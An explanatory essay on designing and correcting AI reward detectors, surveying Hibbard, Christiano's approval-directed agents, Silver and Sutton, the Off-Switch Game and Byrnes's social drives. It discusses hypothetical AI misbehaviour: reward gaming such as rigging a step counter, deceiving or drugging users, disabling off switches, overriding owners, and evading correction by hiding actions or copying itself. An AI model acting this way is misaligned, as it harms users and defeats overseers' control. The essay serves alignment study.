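1. The agent learns a detailed model of the world, including a model of every person.
2. For each plan, it predicts the future the plan would lead to.
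3. It shows that future to the model of each person as she is now, who can explore it in a kind of interactive visualisation and then gives it a value between 0 and 1.
4. It combines these values, giving extra weight to improvements for the least contented, and chooses the plan with the highest total.

Leaving out the extra weighting, the value of a future *h*′ is

*u*(now, *h*′) = average over all people *d* of *u*_d(now)(*h*′),

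where *u*_d(now) stands for person *d*'s present values. The error in the 2001 plan amounts to using *u*_d(*h*′) instead, the values she would hold in that future. For example, suppose a robot can repair its owner's house or drug her. After the repair she would rate her life 0.8, and on the drug 1. Shown both futures today, she rates them 0.7 and 0.1. A robot that uses her future values drugs her, and one that uses her present values repairs the house. Hibbard also counts only people who exist now, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please.

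A weakness is that people judge the future by looking at it rather than living in it. Hibbard admits that this is less accurate, but thinks people in general would recognise a catastrophe when they saw one. They probably would if it were visible, but a worktop with a toxic film left by a solvent also looks fine in a visualisation, which the agent itself supplies. Like the user reading a log, the modelled person sees only part of what happens, so the remedy still has the problem of partial observation.

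People's present values also go out of date. Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and proposes that the agent relearn people's values regularly, perhaps at every step. The agent gains nothing by changing people, because it judges each plan by their present values. But its actions will still change what people read, buy and get used to, and so change their values, which it will then relearn. The scheme therefore removes the incentive to reshape people but doesn't prevent their values from drifting slowly in ways nobody chose.

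The scheme also requires the agent to observe everyone closely enough to predict what they would say. Hibbard calls his own design "collectivist and intrusive" and says this conflicts with his somewhat libertarian instincts. No one could compute the scheme exactly, so a real version would depend on approximate models of people, which would make mistakes.

### Approval before the act

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related idea in the 2010s, the *approval-directed agent*. It does only what its overseer would approve of, based on her current judgement before it acts. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, defends this idea but rejects the training method that Christiano built around it, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

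An agent that maximises a person's future approval has a reason to deceive or brainwash her. If she judges the plan now, "brainwash the owner" gets a low score, because she hasn't been brainwashed yet. In 2018, Abram Demski compared this approach with agents that judge plans by their present reward function and so have no reason to rewrite it. In decoupled approval, the agent also asks about actions separately from carrying them out, but the purpose is to stop it from corrupting the feedback channel.

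Judging plans in advance would have prevented the robot hand from misleading people. The result looked good on camera, but people would have rejected a plan to put the hand where it hides the gap. This method works only if the plan is described honestly and completely and the person understands its consequences.

Demski raised two further difficulties. The first is that an overseer can't inspect every plan, because even somebody going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. The agent would need a learned substitute for her. This substitute can differ from the real person, and an agent that searches through millions of plans is likely to find the ones that the substitute overrates. The second is that the overseer may not be competent to judge a plan. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing new technology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma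 flux resonances". The overseer doesn't know what this means, so neither she nor an accurate imitation of her can say whether it is a good plan. A strict agent would have to give up the idea, and a lenient one would be acting without her judgement.

Byrnes thinks human pride shows that something like approval-direction can work in a capable mind. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but the thought of tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest repels him, because he immediately imagines Hugh disapproving of the plan. Alex may still go through with it if other motives are stronger. Byrnes offers this as a case to study and says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design.

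One reader of the essay objected that nothing corrects an imagined judge who drifts away from what is actually good. The man's real friend can at least tell him he has misunderstood, but an AI that consulted only a frozen copy of its owner's judgement would never hear her corrections.

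## Detectors that keep learning, and other alternatives to a frozen one

An AI system can respond to its owner's corrections only if some part of its detector can still change. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers hard-wire a recogniser of human happiness into super-intelligent machines. Within a few years he accepted that the recogniser had to be changeable, and in his revised plan people keep correcting it after the machine starts to act.

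### Learning happiness from people's agreement

In June 2006 Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he rejected the hard-wiring, and asked him to criticise a 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky summarised that paper's design as having two layers. In one, the machine learns a definition of happiness, which is reinforced by people's agreement. In the other, it learns behaviour that leads to happiness as currently defined.

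Hibbard changed his mind because he expected people to change. If they took on other physical forms, a super-intelligent machine might modify its own recogniser to keep classifying them as people, so its designers might as well plan for that from the start. Hibbard kept the idea in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), where his machines would continually relearn how to classify people and their emotions, reinforced by "agreement with the general human consensus".

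Relearning helps with the smiley-face problem. As soon as somebody saw a tiny smiley and said it wasn't happy, a recogniser that was still learning would drop every concept that counted it as happy.

Yudkowsky replied that he saw no relevant difference between the two plans. The machine now has to recognise agreement, and it might count "tiny molecular speakers" that chirp "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it. A third layer that corrected the concept of agreement would need its own examples and have the same problem.

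He is right that some part of the system always goes uncorrected, but the designers can choose which part. They can choose a count of signed ballots, which has few borderline cases, over a definition of happiness, which nobody can make precise enough for a machine. That doesn't help against a machine that can forge ballots or intimidate voters. With a weaker machine, people can still see a mistake and correct it, so the extra layer is an improvement.

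### Retraining a detector in use

Companies already release a system, collect people's reactions to its current behaviour, update the detector and train the system further. Updating the detector repairs the kind of fault that makes a frozen reward model vulnerable to overoptimisation, because the new data come from the behaviour that the old detector encouraged.

The system's search for high scores helps find the detector's faults. The household robot has 1,000 possible evening routines, 9 of which are bad but get high scores. Engineers who tested routines at random would need about 900 tests on average to find all nine. A robot that always performs its highest-scoring routine would expose them in nine evenings if each of the nine outscores every good routine, the owner complains each time, and the engineers correct the score after each complaint.

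The owner has to live through those nine evenings, which is tolerable if the robot drops plates but not if it leaves the gas on. She also has to notice what went wrong, because fresh data can bring the detector closer to her approval but can't correct the approval itself. If the robot hides a chipped glass and she presses green without noticing, retraining adds one more example in favour of hiding glasses.

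Results from 2025 and 2026 show both the benefits and the drawbacks of updating a detector. The judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained almost never accepted an empty answer, but they knew which examples to add only because an earlier training run had collapsed. When Peng and colleagues corrected their detector's bias against justified refusals, it became less accurate on harmless requests. A company that changes its detector therefore has to retest it on the cases it used to judge correctly. Cursor's five-hour training cycle would allow about 1,750 rounds a year, far too many for people to check thoroughly.

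A detector that keeps learning can also get worse, as may have happened when OpenAI added thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's reward. This can happen even if all users give honest feedback. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users like chatty answers and 40% like brief ones, and the company retrains the detector every month on feedback from its current users. If the chatbot gives chatty answers and a tenth of the remaining users who prefer brief ones leave each month, their share falls from 40% to about 16% in a year. Although no user's preference has changed, the detector then learns that brief answers are unpopular.

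### Letting satisfaction choose the reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a more ambitious kind of continual learning. They expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They object to rewards from experts who judge an action before seeing its consequences, because an agent trained on such judgements can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment. People can provide grounded rewards too, for instance by reporting how a cake tasted instead of judging the recipe.

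This is nearly the opposite of an approval-directed agent, whose overseer judges a plan before it can affect her. Silver and Sutton give up that protection so the agent can surpass its overseer's knowledge.

Their reward function would be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. If the user asks for help with her fitness, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. Her reported satisfaction then adjusts the combination. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels:

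- The lower level finds a policy π_*w* that maximises the reward *r*_*w*, where *w* is the current set of weights on the signals.
- The upper level looks for the weights *w* whose policy π_*w* makes the user most satisfied.

Suppose the reward has only two signals, steps and sleep, each scored from 0 to 1, and the agent can get its user to walk either at five in the morning or in the evening.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Reward with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
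|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at five | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Evening walk | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Shake the step counter | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With the first set of weights and only the two walks to choose from, the agent wakes her at five. She says she is miserable, the weights shift, and the agent switches to evening walks. Silver and Sutton think the same process could correct a system that was making too many paperclips, since signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

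The third plan comes from Steven Byrnes's reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He suggests that the agent could take the user's step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. In the table, this plan scores higher than the evening walk if steps are given any weight. If only sleep is given weight, the agent could drug the user.

Byrnes imagines a system with 100 signals and calls the space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of signals leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, even a clever method of choosing among them won't help. The agent could also interfere with the upper level by forcing the user to report that she is satisfied, or by changing her until she is.

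Silver and Sutton could answer that a user whose tracker has been stolen will complain. Byrnes accepts that this kind of trial and error works today and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers' corrections as an obstacle, which it could avoid by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere. He extrapolates from a handful of examples when he claims that every combination is dangerous, and he says he may have misread a vague proposal. But Silver and Sutton give no reason in it to think that a safe combination exists. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver doesn't claim to have the answers and says that making such a system safe needs an enormous amount of research.

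### Treating the signal as evidence

In all these designs, the agent tries to raise a number. It could instead try to do what the person wants, without being sure what that is, and use her signals to find out. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how this changes the way an agent responds to correction.

In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner is *U*. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which gives her *U*, switch itself off, which gives her 0, or announce the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

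Suppose the robot wants to clear out a drawer of old letters. It thinks there is a 70% chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 4, and a 30% chance that she treasures them, in which case clearing them is worth −6.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8, because she stops the robot exactly when the letters matter to her.

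The robot gains 1.8 by leaving the off switch alone. A robot that maximised a fixed score would have a reason to disable a red button, since each press lowers its score by a point, but this robot would lose useful information by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the owner chooses rationally, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

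The result depends on the robot believing that her decision is related to her interests. If it believed that she pressed the switch at random, with probability 0.5, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and it would clear the drawer at once.

It also depends on how often she makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 2.8 × (1 − *e*) − 1.8 × *e*, which falls below 1.0 when *e* exceeds 39%. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

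| Robot's confidence that the letters are rubbish | Owner's error rate above which it acts without waiting |
|---|---|
| 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 99% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

The last row matches a corollary from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that a robot certain of its goal defers only to a perfectly rational person. Sometimes we don't want a machine to defer, as in their example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is 99% sure of something false will also override its owner and treat her objection as a mistake.

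For simplicity, the calculation assumes she errs at the same rate whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she errs mostly when the stakes are low, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that such assumptions are typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on five statistics. Engineers can use this result to predict what a robot will do, provided they have described its beliefs correctly.

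### When the robot's model of her is wrong

Milli and colleagues showed that a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve an imperfect person better than one that always obeys. They also examined what happens when the description is wrong. Their robot models the value of an action as a weighted sum of features and estimates the weights from a series of orders. Inferring someone's goals from their behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

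With a correct model, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person giving them. If that person makes more mistakes, the benefit is eventually larger because there is more to correct, but it arrives more slowly because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

With a wrong model of people's preferences, the robot may disobey sensible orders. Suppose a coffee robot scores drinks only by a weighted sum of size and strength, and offers a small weak one (−1, −1), a medium one (0, 0) and a large strong one (1, 1). If the two weights add up to *t*, the drinks score −*t*, 0 and *t*. The medium drink never beats both of the others, and ties with them only when *t* is zero. A customer who orders it gets one of the others, because the robot's model cannot represent someone who prefers a medium coffee.

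Extra, irrelevant features instead make the robot obey more than it should. Milli and colleagues found this safer than a missing feature, because the robot with extra features still did better in their simulations than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend giving a robot a model that is too rich rather than too simple.

They also suggest checking how a robot responds to a person's first order. A robot that uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the weights that make the person's orders most probable, should nearly always obey that order, because it has no other evidence about her. If it would disobey first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should defer to her.

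This kind of estimate also leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged if the robot misjudges how error-prone she is, because the mistake multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor. The method that would be optimal with a perfect model lacks this protection, so a designer may do better with one that would be slightly worse if the model were perfect.

### Wants and mistakes look alike

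All these robots need an assumption about how people's choices go wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the robots can't also learn this from behaviour.

Any behaviour is the joint product of what a person wants and how she turns wants into choices. Take the owner who tells her robot to wash a wool jumper at 60 degrees. At least four explanations fit:

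| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A clean jumper that still fits | Reasonably well, but she doesn't know about wool |
| Exactly what the order brings about | Perfectly |
| The opposite of what the order brings about | As badly as possible |
| Nothing in particular | By reflex |

A longer record of her orders doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever she does next. Scientists usually choose between such explanations with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, and can be simpler. For instance, an explanation that assumes she always gets exactly what she wants doesn't need a theory of her mistakes.

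Asking her isn't enough by itself, because the robot can learn from "you've ruined my jumper" that she is unhappy only if it already assumes that people complain about things they dislike. That is a very good assumption, and people rely on many like it to understand one another. The theorem allows for a robot that understands its owner, but some of that understanding has to come from outside the record of her behaviour. If the engineers get that part wrong, more data won't correct it.

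### Inborn detectors

Evolution has had to solve a similar problem, because an animal must respond correctly to its mother and its neighbours even though its genes can't contain a description of them. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's account of how brains do this. A learning subsystem learns almost anything from experience, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals and the reward signals that shape the learning.

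Human babies turn towards simple face-like patterns soon after birth. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, suggests that people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to cues such as faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. These detectors are crude, and they are frozen in the sense that experience doesn't change them.

In other animals, we can easily see how crude such detectors can be. A herring gull chick gets food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated trigger a *supernormal stimulus*. The rod sets off the chick's detector, as the meaningless pictures that Nguyen and colleagues found set off image classifiers.

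Cuckoos exploit the same weakness. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls as rapidly as a whole brood of young warblers, and the parents bring it about as much food as they would bring a brood. Over many generations, cuckoo chicks whose calls drew more food were more likely to survive, so natural selection worked as a search for high scores on the warblers' detector. The detector still works well enough in most nests, because most nests have no cuckoo.

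People are less easily fooled, partly because they learn so much beyond what is inborn. Byrnes describes how someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about bees after reading an essay or making friends who love them. What people learn can even override the innate reward. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brains would reward them for taking it. Byrnes points out that this behaviour, though admirable in a person, is alarming to an engineer because an AI might likewise reject or alter the reward function its engineers gave it.

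### Copying sympathy and the wish for approval

Byrnes thinks that two human drives might be worth copying. *Sympathy Reward* makes a person feel good when a friend feels good and bad when the friend feels bad. *Approval Reward* does the same when the friend is thinking about that person. As he explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Approval Reward also works when nobody else is there. If someone imagines what her friend Zoe would think of her, she feels a little of the pleasure or shame she would feel if Zoe were there. He thinks this is the source of people's pride in following social norms.

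An approval detector with a button doesn't reproduce this, even if the owner secretly presses it whenever she catches the robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules. The owner presses the button in response to behaviour she can see, whereas human Approval Reward depends partly on the person's own thoughts, as when the mere idea of tricking Hugh repelled Alex.

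Byrnes also thinks each drive needs the other. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want to maximize people's pleasure, and might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. Approval Reward would add respect for people's own choices. Designers might improve on the human version by leaving out the drives' hostile counterparts (the pleasure of seeing enemies suffer and the urge to provoke them).

To build Approval Reward, engineers would first have to find the concepts of human emotions in the AI's model of the world and connect them to the reward. Ordinary face and speech classifiers could signal when the AI is dealing with a person. The AI would then talk to people who judged its work, and the engineers could choose whose approval mattered to it. Byrnes admits that nobody knows how to build it yet, and that scientists haven't worked out all the details of how it works in humans. He is discussing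 future systems that learn as brains do. Today's language models show some similar behaviour because they imitate human writing, and he takes no position on whether that behaviour will last as they become more powerful.

Byrnes has several doubts about his own plan:

- The innate detectors might draw the line in the wrong place, so that the AI ignored people as most of us ignore bacteria, or spent resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
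- People may behave well partly because they could get caught, and a far more powerful AI wouldn't have to worry about that.
- The desire for pleasure might slowly win. An AI that wanted to respect social norms could gradually shift the norms until they allowed the heroin drips.
- Seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Every time a person approves of the AI, she expresses approval, but the AI hasn't been honest every time.

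On the second doubt, he concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up correctly. The human evidence is limited in the case that matters most, because no person has ever had as large a power advantage over everyone else as the machines he has in mind would have.

The last doubt again raises the problem of sycophancy, which is seen in systems trained on people's ratings. Byrnes hopes to avoid it by having the AI start with a dislike of feeling confused instead. He traces his own honesty to this dislike, which grew into pride in working things out and telling people the truth. An AI that started the same way might become what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would tell its owner that she was wrong even if she didn't want to hear it. This is his current favourite plan, although he says that he hates it and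 expects it to fail.

### Freeze it or keep updating?

Each design replaces the main assumption behind a frozen detector with a different one, and fails in its own way.

| Design | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector | New situations will resemble the tested ones | The agent finds an error that nobody can correct |
| Retrained detector | People notice mistakes in time | It learns from people who are misled, altered or unrepresentative |
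| Reward adjusted by satisfaction | Some combination of signals is safe to maximise | The agent games the signals or the satisfaction report |
| Signal as evidence | The model of the person's wants and mistakes is roughly right | The agent becomes sure of something false and overrides her |
| Copied social drives | Engineers can reproduce them, and they work without a balance of power | The agent values the wrong things, or only wants to look good |

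Retraining has the clearest advantage for an ordinary product, because most mistakes are visible and reversible. An agent that treats signals as evidence has a reason to accept correction, which the other designs lack, but that reason weakens as the agent grows more confident. The reward adjusted by satisfaction and the copied drives are still sketches, so their failures are predictions.

Byrnes describes the choice between freezing and updating as a dilemma he keeps revisiting without resolving. Suppose a system labels an AI's behaviour good or bad, and the labels shape what the AI wants. If the system keeps labelling, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant by them. If it stops, the AI goes on learning about the world, and the old labels gradually lose their meaning. For example, an AI that has learned it is bad to read its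 owner's letters might later have to decide whether that covers a scan of her brain.

He finds both options unacceptable, but he tentatively prefers to keep updating, partly because people already revise their values as the world changes, without a frozen standard to check the revisions against. He would also rely on the AI to foresee how its values might drift and to protect the important ones. That would work only if its values were good by the time it started protecting them.
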